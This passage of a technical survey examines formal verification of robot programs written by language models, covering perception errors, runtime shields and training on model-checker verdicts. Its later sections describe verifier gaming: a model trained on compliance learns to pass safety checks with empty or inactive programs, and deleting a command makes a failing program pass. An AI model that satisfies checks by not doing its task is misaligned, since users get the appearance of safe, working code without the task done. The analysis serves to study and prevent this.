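| Learned automata (CEDAR) | Inventory of symbols with code behind them | Whether a skill obeys a learned constraint | Fixed milestones, such as having three cobblestones | The learned constraint may not match the instruction | Simulated agents that reuse skills under new constraints |
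| Plan with tool contracts (Soteria) | Precondition and postcondition for each tool | Contracts, progress and policies | Arguments, results and the origin of values | No waiting loops, and the agent may depart from the plan | Software agents that work with records |
| Planning domain (NL2PDDL2Prog) | Preconditions and effects tied to perception functions | Whether the plan reaches its goal and meets each precondition | Facts about objects | The inferred domain may be wrong | Handling objects in a scene that only the robot changes |
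| XML mission checked with SPIN | Schema of robot actions | Whether the mission includes the requested tasks in order | Action parameters and sensor thresholds | No "always" rules, and a model writes the specification | Finding misread requests from non-experts |
| Behavior tree (BehaVerify) | Nodes that read variables or act | Temporal-logic rules, including what remains possible | Whole numbers within limits and named values | The user must model how the surroundings respond | Robots that must keep reacting to changes |
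| Executable skill model (ProSkill) | Skills linked to C or C++ commands | Order, time limits and possible failures | Whole numbers within limits and named values | Checking can take days | Long-lived missions with deadlines or parallel tasks |

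## Testing whether the functions do what the check assumes

Every method described so far links a symbol to a function and assumes the function works. The model checker treats the road as clear whenever `pedestrian_observed()` returns false. If the camera has missed someone, a program that passed the check can still drive the car at them. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a thesis on verifiable robots, Quartey (2026) asks whether a robot's actions produced the intended effects and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality, neither of which a proof about function calls can establish.

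A designer can make the assumption about the sensor explicit by using one variable for the state of the road and another for what the function returns:

```
VAR
    pedestrian : boolean;   -- a pedestrian is in the road
    reported   : boolean;   -- pedestrian_observed() returns true
INVAR
    pedestrian -> reported
```

The program's transitions now depend on `reported`, while the rule G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity) still refers to `pedestrian`. Program B, which keeps stopping until it finds the road clear, passes only because the last line rules out missed pedestrians. Without that line, NuSMV would find a run in which a pedestrian is in the road, the function returns false, and the robot drives.

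Program B would still pass if the function sometimes reported pedestrians who aren't there. But the robot dog's rule that it may signal only after seeing its target needs `reported -> target`, which allows misses but excludes false detections. Changing a detector's confidence threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so the designer should check which errors the rules allow before setting it.

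### Missed pedestrians

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of checks, and the misses are independent. A robot running program B must wait for someone who stays in the road for 50 checks. The probability that the detector detects them every time is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one miss. A single miss makes the robot drive, because the program drives as soon as a check indicates that the road is clear.

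Requiring two clear checks in a row looks like an easy remedy, because if misses are independent, the chance of two consecutive misses somewhere in the 50 checks is about 1.9%.

But the misses are probably not independent. Two camera images taken a moment apart are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first miss (dark clothing, low sun, a parked van that hides half the body) is probably still there in the second. Suppose the detector still misses 2% of the time overall, but 90% of misses are followed by another miss at the next check. The misses now come in clusters, so the chance of at least one in 50 checks falls to about 11%. A second look barely helps, because the chance of two misses in a row somewhere in those 50 checks is still about 10%.

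Both detectors have the same average miss rate, so you can't tell from that rate alone whether checking twice helps. In an extreme case, the detector could miss the same 2% of pedestrians at every check and never miss the rest. A second check also does little for someone who steps out just before it, because the detector has only one chance to see them.

Errors are more likely to be independent if the second look comes from a different sensor or position. *Co-GLANCE* (2026) applies this to teams of robots. In its search-and-rescue example, when an aerial robot detects something with confidence below 0.6403, a ground robot drives over to look. The system also calculates a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least 80% of the time. These figures come from the paper's small, illustrative image classifier, so a real team would need its own numbers.

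### Readings that are out of date

A reading that was correct when the camera took the image can be wrong by the time the program uses it. Many robots run the detector separately from the program, and the sensing function returns the detector's latest result. If the detector handles five images a second and each result arrives 0.3 seconds after the image, a reading can be up to 0.5 seconds old. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in that time. If the camera fails, the function may keep returning "no pedestrian" indefinitely.

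Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that the output of a perception component include its uncertainty and the period for which it is valid. They also want the component to report "unknown" when it has no usable observation. A sensing function in the 2024 interface can return only true or false, so the designer has to choose which of them "unknown" becomes. For pedestrians, true is the safe choice:

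```
def pedestrian_observed():
    image, taken_at = camera.latest()
    if time.monotonic() - taken_at > 0.2:
        return True
    return detector.sees(image, "person")
```

This doesn't work for the robot dog's `target_observed()`, because two rules depend on it in opposite ways. If an outdated reading counts as true, the dog may signal when there is no target. If it counts as false, the dog may keep navigating with the target in view, which the other rule forbids. The interface needs a separate function, such as `target_reading_valid()`, so that a program can stop when the answer is unknown.

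### Actions that end late, fail or interfere

A call to `stop()` may return as soon as it has sent the command, so the program's next line may run a few milliseconds later, while the robot is still moving. A robot that is moving at 1 metre per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 2 seconds and 1 metre to stop. If `go_to("lounge")` returns before the drive is over, a program that then calls `is_in_room("backpack")` searches the room the robot is leaving.

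The designer can make `stop()` wait until the wheels have stopped, and report an error if they haven't stopped within a time limit. For `go_to`, the separate arrival function suggested earlier works better than waiting.

A command can also last too long if the robot, like the drone mentioned earlier, keeps moving at its last commanded velocity. The pedestrian rule forbids publishing a new command, so a program that publishes one command and then spends several steps checking for cars obeys the rule even while the robot rolls toward a pedestrian. To prevent this, the drive software can stop the robot unless the program repeats the command within, say, half a second.

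Other actions fail silently. A gripper may close beside a handle, and the function that moved it still returns 0. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a benchmark, CodeActionBench, that scores the motion and the task separately because a robot can make the commanded motion without completing the task.

A vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text) can judge from pictures whether an action worked, but not reliably. The same survey reports a test of 13 such judges on robot manipulation, in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. If the best judge did equally well on both, it would judge 23 of every 100 failed actions to be successful.

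Quartey's system PACTS learns skills that produce a motion together with a prediction of its effects, such as which propositions will become true. The robot can use these predictions to monitor its progress and replan when something goes wrong. Even when the robot moves an object successfully, its map becomes wrong unless it records the change. A second system, REALM, therefore updates a three-dimensional model of the scene after each planned movement of an object.

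Functions that work separately can still interfere with each other. Suppose `go_to` starts navigation software that sends a velocity command ten times a second, and `stop()` sends a single command with zero velocity. If the program calls `stop()` during a drive, the next navigation command arrives within a tenth of a second and the robot keeps driving. Both functions pass their own tests, but `stop()` also has to cancel the navigation goal. In another robot, a function that turns the camera to look for a backpack might leave no sensor covering the road. Zheng and colleagues note that system failures often come from unsafe interactions between components rather than from a single wrong prediction.

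### A guarantee based on confidence scores

Before they turned to programs, some of the researchers who developed the 2024 method tried to include perception errors in the guarantee itself. *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) presents two algorithms from 2023. The first, LLM2Automata, builds an automaton from a list of steps in prose, as GLM2FSA did. It also has GPT-4 write a precondition and an effect for each action. For crossing a road, the precondition is that the agent is at the crossing and the light is green.

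The second algorithm, Automata2Env, uses camera images to decide whether these conditions are true:

1. The agent takes an image and passes it, along with the text of each proposition, to Grounded-SAM, a vision-language model that can look for any object described in words.
2. Grounded-SAM returns a confidence score for each object it detects, or zero if it finds nothing.
3. A proposition counts as true if its score is above 0.45, false if it is below 0.2, and uncertain in between.
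4. The automaton takes a transition whose condition is true. If a reading is uncertain, it stays in the same state and the agent does nothing.

In the road-crossing demonstration, Grounded-SAM mistook a red light for a green one with a confidence of 0.4. The score fell in the uncertain range, so the agent waited.

To derive a guarantee, Yang, Neary and Topcu tested the verdicts on Argoverse, a set of labelled driving images, and found that "true" was right 98.3% of the time and "false" 97.5%. They then used a model checker to show that the automaton obeys its rule if every verdict other than "uncertain" is right. They conclude that an agent that relies on at most N such verdicts in a run obeys the rule with a probability of at least 0.975ᴺ. The demonstration used five, which gives a minimum probability of about 88%.

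Multiplying the probabilities treats the errors as independent, and the paper gives no argument for this assumption. It hardly matters for short runs. However the errors are correlated, the probability of at least one is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so five verdicts with an error rate of 2.5% are all right at least 1 − 5 × 0.025 = 87.5% of the time. For 50 verdicts, multiplying gives only a 28% chance that all are right, and the sum exceeds 1, so without independence there is no guarantee.

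The 97.5% figure is a more serious problem because it holds only if the images in the task resemble those in the test set. Yang, Neary and Topcu state this assumption, but they use the same figure for a robot arm that removes red blocks from a table. The arm's guarantee of 0.975³, about 93%, is therefore based on evidence from driving images.

Even with similar images, the accuracy of a verdict depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a detector reports "green" for 95% of green lights and 2% of red ones. If half the lights are green, about 98% of its "green" verdicts are right. If only one in ten is green, the share falls to 84%.

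The uncertain range doesn't catch every error. When Grounded-SAM fails to find a pedestrian, the score is zero, so the result is "false" rather than uncertain. If the agent keeps looking at a red light whose score for "green" varies around 0.4, the score may eventually rise above 0.45.

### Separating perception from planning

When a robot plans from camera images, a bad result may come from misreading the scene or from planning badly. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) score these two sources of error separately. They tested the method on driving tasks with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that reads an image and writes a plan in prose.

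Their perception score is based on conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to turn a model's confidence into an error rate. The examples are 3,000 objects in 542 images from the driving simulator Carla. For a new object, the method takes the model's confidence in the second most likely class. If this is 0.2, the score is the share of the 3,000 objects whose correct class received more than 0.2. If the score is below 0.7, the robot has to look again by turning the camera, switching to another one or waiting briefly.

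Bhatt and colleagues describe the score as a lower bound on the probability of a correct identification, but it can be too high. Suppose half of all images are easy ones, on which the model always gives the correct class a confidence of 0.99. On the other half, the hard ones, it gives its first choice 0.6 and its second 0.4, and the first choice is right only half the time. The correct class received more than the second choice's 0.4 in all the easy examples and half of the hard ones, so a hard image gets a score of 0.75. The robot accepts the image, although the model identifies only about half of such images correctly.

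Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate chosen in advance, whereas this method derives the rate from each image's own confidences. The score can still help decide when to look again, but a pedestrian the detector misses has no score, so nothing prompts a second look.

For the planning score, the model writes plans for 400 simulated scenes and judges whether each plan obeys ten traffic rules. A model checker then determines which plans actually do. The results show how the model's confidence in a "yes" relates to whether the plan passes. On the road, the robot looks up the score that matches the model's confidence in a new plan instead of running the model checker. This is faster but gives an estimate rather than a proof.

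The tests used 50 real driving scenes:

| Setup | Perception score | Planning score | Probability of obeying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | not reported |
| Original model, looks again when unsure | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Fine-tuned on verified plans | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Fine-tuned on verified plans from clear images only | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

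The procedure partly guarantees the rise in the perception score, because the robot keeps looking until the score passes 0.7. The planning score hardly changed when the images improved, so most of the original model's problems were in planning, and a better camera would not have fixed them. A single combined score would not have shown whether the problems were in perception or planning.

After fine-tuning, 4 of the 50 plans still broke a rule. All four had planning scores below 0.7, so a robot that carried out only plans scoring above 0.7 would have had no violations. But at most 46 plans would remain, too few to show that violations are rare. With no violations in 46 independent plans, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

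### Blocking unsafe actions during the run

A designer can also add a safeguard that checks each action just before the robot carries it out. *Plug in the Safety Chip*, the source of the re-prompting method compared with SELP earlier, does this for robots that a language model controls step by step. A person writes the constraints in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. The system turns the formulas into an automaton and tracks which of its propositions are true during the run.

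When the model proposes an action, the system works out how the propositions would change. Like SELP, it blocks any action after which the robot could no longer satisfy the constraints. It then prompts the model again.

In 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints, this system never broke a constraint when an expert had checked the formulas. Without that check, it obeyed the constraints in 84% of runs in one set of tests and 94% in the other. A model with only the experts' constraints in its prompt obeyed them in 54% and 62%. In a test on a Spot robot dog with up to ten constraints, the system obeyed them in 100% of runs and a model with the constraints in its prompt in 34%.

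These results evaluate the programs' logic but not the robot's perception. The method assumes "perfect truth value functions and transition model". In the household tests, the simulator supplied the location and state of every object, and the test on Spot assumed no mechanical failures. If a fridge door swings open again after the robot closes it, the automaton will still treat it as closed unless a sensor reports the change.

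Blocking the next unsafe action isn't always enough, because a robot may already be in a situation where every action is unsafe. Suppose its speed must not exceed 3 on slippery ground and can change by at most 4 per step. If it reaches ice at a speed of 10, it can slow only to 6 in one step. To be safe, it must never exceed 7 on dry ground, although this limit isn't explicit in the rules.

Shield synthesis finds such hidden limits before the robot starts. It treats the surroundings as an opponent that can choose any permitted readings, and looks for a strategy that follows the rules whatever the opponent does. The result is a *shield*, a small automaton that receives each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to a state where the rules can no longer be guaranteed.

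In *SafeTap* (2026), Rodríguez and Sánchez built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a string of bits that specifies the gait, speed, turning and posture. A second string describes the surroundings, including the type of ground, the slope and the distance to obstacles. At each step, the shield uses both strings to either pass the action on or correct it. The shield covers every possible action string, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the language model.

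In each of three setups, the robot ran 480 scenarios of 1,000 steps. Without the shield, it broke the rules 495 times when following a person's instructions, 560 times when a language model planned the route, and 356 times when the planner also received explanations of past corrections. With the shield, it never broke the rules. The shield used about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. It also slowed the robot down. In a separate test with odd or vague instructions, the average speed level fell from about 11 to about 7.

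The shield relies on the readings it receives. If the ground sensor reports dry ground on ice, the shield will let the robot gallop. Some guarantees can also depend on assumptions about the surroundings, such as the slope changing by at most two levels per step, and a faulty sensor can break those assumptions. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave sensor noise and uncertain perception to later work.

A simple safeguard for the outdoor robot would be a version of `velocity_publisher()` that checks for a pedestrian immediately before it sends a command. This shortens the time between the check and the movement, but it doesn't help with missed pedestrians if it uses the same camera and detector as the program. A laser scanner that stops the robot when anything is close would be more useful, because it is less likely to fail in the same conditions as the camera and detector.

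### A procedure for testing an interface

To test a function, the designer first needs a requirement with numbers in it. For the outdoor robot, the requirements and tests might be:

| Function | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| `pedestrian_observed()` | Reports anyone within 10 metres ahead, using an image at most 0.2 seconds old | People step out at different distances, in different light and clothing |
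| `stop()` | Brings the robot to rest within 1 second and keeps it there | Call it at each speed, on each surface and during a drive |
| `velocity_publisher()` | The robot stops within 0.5 seconds unless the program repeats the command | Send one command, then nothing |

Each sensing function needs separate rates for misses and false detections, measured against something other than the robot's own sensors, such as an observer's notes or a fixed camera. If a detector finds the person in all of 149 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

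Fifty images of the same person count as roughly one trial, because the errors are likely to be related. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that repeating a simulation with the same settings only reproduces the same run. It also notes that always resetting the robot to a convenient position removes the situations where a program most needs testing. The tester should report results for night, rain and partly hidden people separately, because a good average can hide poor results in one of them.

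The designer can work backwards from an acceptable risk to the highest acceptable miss rate. To keep the chance of a miss in 50 independent checks below 1%, the miss rate can be at most about 0.02%. Confirming that would take about 15,000 trials without a miss. Adding a second kind of sensor is usually more practical than running that many trials.

The tester times a sensing function from when someone steps out until the function returns true, and an actuation function from the call until the motion ends. The longest delay matters more than the average and may occur only when the robot's computer is busy, so the tests should run alongside the usual navigation and detection software.

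The tester should unplug the camera, block a wheel and close the lounge door, then check whether the functions report each problem. Calling functions in pairs can reveal interference like that between `go_to` and `stop()`. An interface with eight functions, such as CodeBotler's, has 64 ordered pairs, including each function followed by itself, which is few enough to test them all.

**Logging.** Tests can't cover every situation, so the robot should also keep a log of each run. One system in the same survey, ASPIRE, records every perception and control call with images from before and after it. For a check against temporal-logic rules, the log should also include the propositions. A few lines might look like this, with the last column filled in later by a person or a second sensor:

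| Time | Call | Proposition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | `pedestrian_observed()`, returns false | no pedestrian | A person was 6 metres ahead |
| 0.01 s | `velocity_publisher(0.5, 0)` | publish velocity | The robot began to move at 0.15 s |
| 0.40 s | `pedestrian_observed()`, returns true | pedestrian | The person was still ahead |
| 0.41 s | `stop()` | stop | The robot came to rest at 1.10 s |

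The tester can then run the rule's monitor on the log twice, once with the propositions that the functions reported and once with what really happened. Here the reported sequence obeys the pedestrian rule, but the real one breaks it at the second line, so the fault is in the detector. A verified program should never produce a reported sequence that breaks the rule, so if one does, the fault is not in the detector. Either the translator left out one of the program's runs, the environment model excludes a change that can happen, or the robot ran different code from the version that passed.

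## Using failed checks to correct programs, skills and models

When a program fails, the model checker returns a counterexample that can help produce a better program. The counterexample can go into the next prompt or into a reusable description of a skill. Verdicts on many programs can also serve as training data for the language model or for a classifier that predicts the verdict on a new program.

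The designer should first find out whether the program caused the failure. If the program can't produce the counterexample, the translator is too loose. If the surroundings can't produce it, the environment model is too loose. If the counterexample is possible but harmless, the rule is wrong. A language model that learns from failures the program didn't cause will learn to avoid good behavior. The stop-sign rule with the misplaced "not" could have this effect.

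### Sending the counterexample back with the program

In the 2024 method, Yang, Ward and colleagues send the counterexample to the user, who writes or improves an example program for the prompt. A tool could also send it straight to the language model. The trace {pedestrian}{pedestrian, stop}{publish velocity} is hard to relate to the code, but the translator can record which line produced each state. For program A, which stops once for a pedestrian and then drives, the message could be:

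```
Rule broken: no velocity command in the step after a pedestrian is in view
line 1: pedestrian_observed() returns True
line 2: stop(), while a pedestrian is in view
line 3: velocity_publisher()
```

The model may fix the program only for the run described in the message. If it adds a second `if` that stops the robot again, the new program still fails when a pedestrian is in view during the second stop. Replacing `if` with `while` fixes every such run. The tool therefore has to check each repaired program against all the rules again, and stop after a fixed number of attempts.

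Deleting line 3 also makes program A pass, because a robot that never drives can't break the pedestrian rule. Every method below that rewards a program for obeying rules can likewise reward one that obeys them by not doing its task.

### Training the model on the verdicts

A repaired program helps with one task. To improve a model's later programs as well, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues developed DPO-AF in 2023, as part of their work on driving plans in prose. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. People usually choose the better response, but here a model checker does:

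1. The language model, Llama2-7B, writes several plans for the same task.
2. The model checker counts how many of 15 driving rules each plan satisfies.
3. In each pair of plans, the one that satisfies more rules is the preferred response.
4. DPO trains the model on about 3,000 such pairs.

The share of rules that the plans satisfied rose from 60% to about 90%. In one example, the model's plan before training had the vehicle wait for a green left-turn light and then for oncoming traffic to clear, which failed one rule. After training, the plan had the vehicle turn as soon as the light was green, and it passed all 15 rules. Oncoming cars should have a red light at that moment, so waiting for them may be unnecessary, but it protects against a driver who runs the light. None of the rules requires this wait, so nothing in training favored keeping it.

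In their 2024 method, Yang, Ward and colleagues replaced the ranking with a simpler filter. The model writes several programs for each task and is then trained to reproduce, from the task description, only those that satisfy every rule. The researchers argue that this takes fewer examples than ranking because the model has a definite answer to copy.

The training set for the outdoor robot had 100 examples, with tasks such as going straight for 10 metres or making a 60-degree left turn. The three rules were the pedestrian rule, the equivalent rule for cars and the stop-sign rule. Training ran for 350 passes through the examples. The paper names GPT-4o-mini as the model in its demonstrations but reports less than five minutes of training on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o-mini's weights, so it is unclear how the model could have been trained on that hardware.

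On a separate set of driving tasks, the probability of satisfying the rules rose by "over 50 percent", to nearly 100%. The original model's probability was below 50% if that gain is in percentage points, but could have been as high as 66% if it is relative (66% × 1.5 = 99%). Yang, Ward and colleagues don't say which they mean, and they show the values for each rule only in a chart.

Giving the untrained model one example program in the prompt worked about as well as the training. Providing an example takes much less work, and a person needn't write it, since a tool could use the first program that passes the check. Training makes more sense when a single example doesn't suit all the tasks, or when the prompt has to stay short.

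The trained model also did an average of 30 percent better on robots it had not seen in training. This figure has the same ambiguity, and there is no final value to help resolve it. The test used one task for the indoor robot and one for the robot dog, with 20 programs per task. Chance can strongly affect results from samples this small. If 12 of 20 programs passed a rule before training and 18 of 20 afterward, the gain would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 55. It's also unclear whether the indoor robot was new to the model, because a chart caption lists the backpack rule among the training rules.

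### Editing the prompt

Training requires access to a model's weights, and nobody can read the changed weights to see what the model has learned. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt instead of the weights. GPT-4o writes a plan directly in NuSMV's input language. This avoids translating a Python program, but someone still has to connect the plan's actions to the robot's functions.

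The model checker then calculates a loss, the number of broken rules divided by the total number. A plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules has a loss of 0.2. One call to a language model turns the result into a criticism of the prompt, and a second call uses the criticism to rewrite the prompt. The method repeats this ten times, with 20 sample plans each time. Since the prompt is ordinary text, a person can read every change.

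In the main comparison, the optimized prompt alone satisfied 86.0% of the rules on test tasks, although the abstract gives an improvement from 60% to over 90%. Adding examples written by a person raised the score to 95.0%. Fine-tuning with the 2023 method, which Yang, Hong and colleagues call RLVF, reached 97.8%. A smaller test with three rules and five propositions also gave 86.0%, but with ten rules the score was 71.0%.

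The prompt did better than fine-tuning on new robots. Yang, Hong and colleagues changed only the propositions and rules in the prompt, then tested 20 tasks on each robot:

| Method | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Human-written examples | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning (RLVF) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LAD-VF | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

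The fine-tuned model had learned mostly about driving, while much of the optimized prompt apparently applies to any robot.

The demonstration on the real outdoor robot used the rule G(pedestrian → F stop), which requires the robot to stop at some point after seeing a pedestrian but sets no time limit. A robot that stops only after reaching the pedestrian still satisfies the rule, so passing it is weak evidence that the pedestrian is safe.

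### Rewriting a reusable skill

A loss of 0.2 doesn't tell the language model which rules the plan broke. VASO, from June 2026, sends back more specific feedback and uses it to rewrite a skill. As described earlier, a skill contains the global rules, a local rule for the skill's purpose, a labelling map and a template for plans. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues improve it in a loop:

1. A language model writes the skill.
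2. A model checker tests whether the local rule is consistent with the global rules. If it isn't, the language model writes a new local rule.
3. A second language model uses the skill to write a plan.
4. The model checker tests the plan against all the rules.
5. If the plan fails, the first model receives a message such as "violate specification: G(person observed → X stop)" and revises the skill.
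6. The loop returns to step 3.

The message in step 5 names the broken rule but leaves out the steps that led to the violation. Adding those steps, with line numbers as in the message for program A, would make the fault easier to find.

The paper's example of a skill that failed the consistency check in step 2 is puzzling. The skill's local rule requires the robot to go forward if there is no obstacle or if there is a person, while a global rule requires it to stop for people. These rules conflict only when a person appears, and the published check misses conflicts of that kind. A stricter check or a language model may have found this one.

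The wheeled robot's first template makes the robot drive until it sees a person or obstacle, then exits its loop and stops the robot for good. If someone is in view at the first check and leaves later, the robot never moves, which breaks a rule that it must move at some point if the way is ever clear. After ten revisions, the template keeps checking and makes the robot drive whenever the way is clear.

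The first template for the quadcopter makes it climb at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds, so it reaches 10 metres, but the rule requires it to stay below 10 metres. The revised template halves the speed, so the quadcopter climbs only 5 metres.

The revised quadcopter template still doesn't suit every request. One training prompt asks for a square flight at 0.9 metres per second. If the planner puts that speed into the template, the drone turns each corner by switching from, say, 0.9 metres per second east to 0.9 south. Its velocity then changes by √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27 metres per second, which exceeds the limit of 1. Every plan therefore needs its own check, even if earlier plans from the same skill passed.

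VASO's main result is 97.2% compliance in an evaluation with 11 specifications and 400 plans on the two robots. Optimizing each skill took fewer than 100 samples and less than 20 minutes. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues also report 96.6% in a comparison with other planners and about 95% for plans from skills revised seven times. The best fine-tuned alternative, RLVF, reached 93.5%, and LAD-VF leveled off near 85% after ten steps.

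These percentages are the average share of applicable rules that a plan satisfies, not the share of plans that satisfy every rule. The quadcopter has six rules, so at an average of 97.2%, about 17% of its plans (6 × 2.8%) would be faulty if each faulty plan broke only one rule.

### Predicting the verdict with a classifier

All these methods need rules in temporal logic. *RepV*, from October 2025, trains a classifier for rules that exist only in English, such as "Let pedestrians pass first". It works in four steps:

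1. A language model, the interpreter, reads a program and a rule, answers whether the program complies, and gives a reason.
2. An embedding model turns the program and the reason into a list of 1,536 numbers, which a small neural network reduces to 10.
3. During training, a model checker supplies the right answers for 400 programs, using a formula for each rule. The network learns to separate the cases where the interpreter was right from those where it was wrong.
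4. For a new program, RepV accepts the interpreter's answer if the case falls on the "right" side, and reverses it if it falls on the "wrong" side.

The paper describes this as separating safe plans from unsafe ones, but it defines "safe" to mean that the interpreter's answer is correct. A program that endangers pedestrians therefore counts as safe if the interpreter detects the danger.

In one example, the interpreter classified a program for crossing an intersection as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV classified this answer as wrong and reversed it, and the model checker confirmed that the program complied.

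RepV's verdicts matched the model checker's in at least 95% of cases for a simulated car and the outdoor robot, and at least 90% for a four-legged robot and a drone. Each test had 40 programs and five rules, or 200 verdicts, so up to 10 verdicts could be wrong for each of the first two systems and up to 20 for each of the others. These rates also don't distinguish between rejecting a good program, which wastes time, and approving a bad one, which sends it to the robot.

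RepV is less useful than a model checker for repairing a program. When a program fails, a model checker returns a run that breaks the rule, while RepV gives only the interpreter's reason with its verdict. That reason may be wrong, as it was for the intersection program.

RepV was also slower, taking about 2.5 seconds per program, while the model checker took less than 0.1 seconds. Every rule in the tests had a formula, since Yang, Bhatt and colleagues needed the model checker to score the results. The classifier would be most useful for rules that nobody has managed to write as formulas, but its accuracy on those is unknown.

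RepV also attaches a probability to each verdict. It measures the distance from the new case to the center of the nearer group (right or wrong), then calculates what share of the calibration cases within that distance belong to the group. This probability can be too high for a case near the edge. Suppose 90 calibration cases lie close to the center and all belong to the group, while 10 lie near the edge and only half belong. A new case at the edge gets a probability of 95%, although only half of the cases near it belong to the group. The intersection program was almost as close to one center (1.25) as to the other (1.10), but its verdict received a probability of 97.1%.

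The calculation also assumes that new programs resemble the calibration programs, which may stop being true once a planner has been trained on the verdicts. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues trained planners this way, fine-tuning them on 150 examples to which RepV had assigned at least a 0.8 probability of compliance. According to the model checker, the resulting planner complied 10% to 20% more often than planners trained on unfiltered examples or on examples that the interpreter was confident about. They did not compare it with a planner trained on programs that had passed the model checker, which is the filter used in the 2024 method. That filter would be faster and, for rules with formulas, more accurate.

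### Programs that pass without doing the task

A higher compliance rate doesn't necessarily mean better programs. All seven rules in the 2024 paper only forbid actions, so a model that wrote only empty programs would score 100%.

Filtering can make this problem worse. Suppose 10% of a model's programs leave out the driving command and therefore pass, while 40% of the rest pass. Of every 100 programs, 10 inactive ones and 36 active ones enter the training data, so 22% of the training examples are inactive. A model that learns to imitate them will write inactive programs about twice as often as before.

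There is no direct evidence that this happened in the 2024 experiment. The right-turn program that passed completed its turn on the real robot, so at least one compliant program worked. But Yang, Ward and colleagues don't report task-completion rates from before or after training, so their results can't rule it out.

The 2023 rules are only slightly harder to satisfy by doing nothing. A car that always stops breaks at most three of the 15, which require it to move after a green light or when the road is clear at a stop sign. It satisfies the other 12, or 80%, compared with 60% for the untrained model. DPO-AF would rank this car above one that drives and satisfies 11 rules. In tests in the driving simulator Carla, the trained model's plans obeyed the first five rules more often, but a car can obey all five by staying parked.

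A designer can exclude inactive programs by adding a rule that requires progress. Program B fails the plain rule F publish velocity ("the robot eventually drives"), but passes if the road is repeatedly clear for two steps in a row, so a fairer rule includes that condition:

G F(¬pedestrian ∧ X ¬pedestrian) → F publish velocity.

With the unrestricted environment model, the verdicts are:

| Program | Pedestrian rule | Progress rule |
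|---|---|---|
| Empty program | passes | fails |
| Only calls `stop()` | passes | fails |
| A (stops once, then drives) | fails | passes |
| B (waits until the road is clear) | passes | passes |

Only program B passes both. The 2024 filter admits a program to the training data only if it satisfies every rule, so adding the progress rule would exclude every program that never drives. The measured compliance rate would fall by the share of programs that had passed by staying still. The effect is weaker in a method that averages over rules. With three driving rules and one progress rule, an empty program still scores 75%, so a designer should make progress a condition for passing instead of averaging it with the other rules.

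Some of the later work includes rules of this kind:

| Method | Rules that require more than stopping | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-AF (2023) | 3 of 15 | Not reported |
| 2024 fine-tuning | None of 7 | Demonstrations only |
| LAD-VF | The indoor robot must ask after seeing a person | Demonstrations only |
| RepV | Driving on a clear road, and stepping around obstacles | Demonstrations only |
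| VASO | Moving when the way is clear, turning for obstacles, and flying | Measured in simulation |

Progress rules can conflict with safety rules. LAD-VF's progress rule for the indoor robot, G(human observed → F ask), requires the robot to eventually ask whenever it observes a person, while the backpack rule forbids asking unless the backpack is there too. If the robot observes a person and the backpack never appears, no program can satisfy both rules. The designer could limit the progress rule to cases where a person and the backpack keep appearing together.

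A progress rule may also be very weak. VASO's rule for the wheeled robot requires it to move at some point if the way is ever clear. A robot that moves for one step and then stops for the rest of the run satisfies this rule. A stronger rule would require the robot to move again and again as long as the way keeps clearing, but that would be wrong for a task that ends. Even VASO's revised template, written for the task of driving 5 metres and turning left, includes neither the distance nor the turn, so the planner has to add both.

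For this reason, a designer should also measure whether the robot finishes its task. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues did so for four VASO skills, using five new prompts per skill and five plans per prompt. Safety scores ranged from 92% to 100%, and 20 to 24 of the 25 plans for each skill (80% to 96%) completed the task. This is the best evidence in these studies that high compliance didn't come from inactive robots.

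They also cite a "task feasibility" of 97% as evidence that the skills are not merely cautious, but this appears to be the share of skills that passed the consistency check after one revision, up from 89% at first. It doesn't measure whether a robot carried out the skills or completed a task.

Separate rates for safety and completion do not show how many plans were both safe and successful. If 23 of 25 plans obeyed every rule and 20 of 25 finished the task, between 18 and 20 did both. The simulator runs already contain the data needed to count them exactly.
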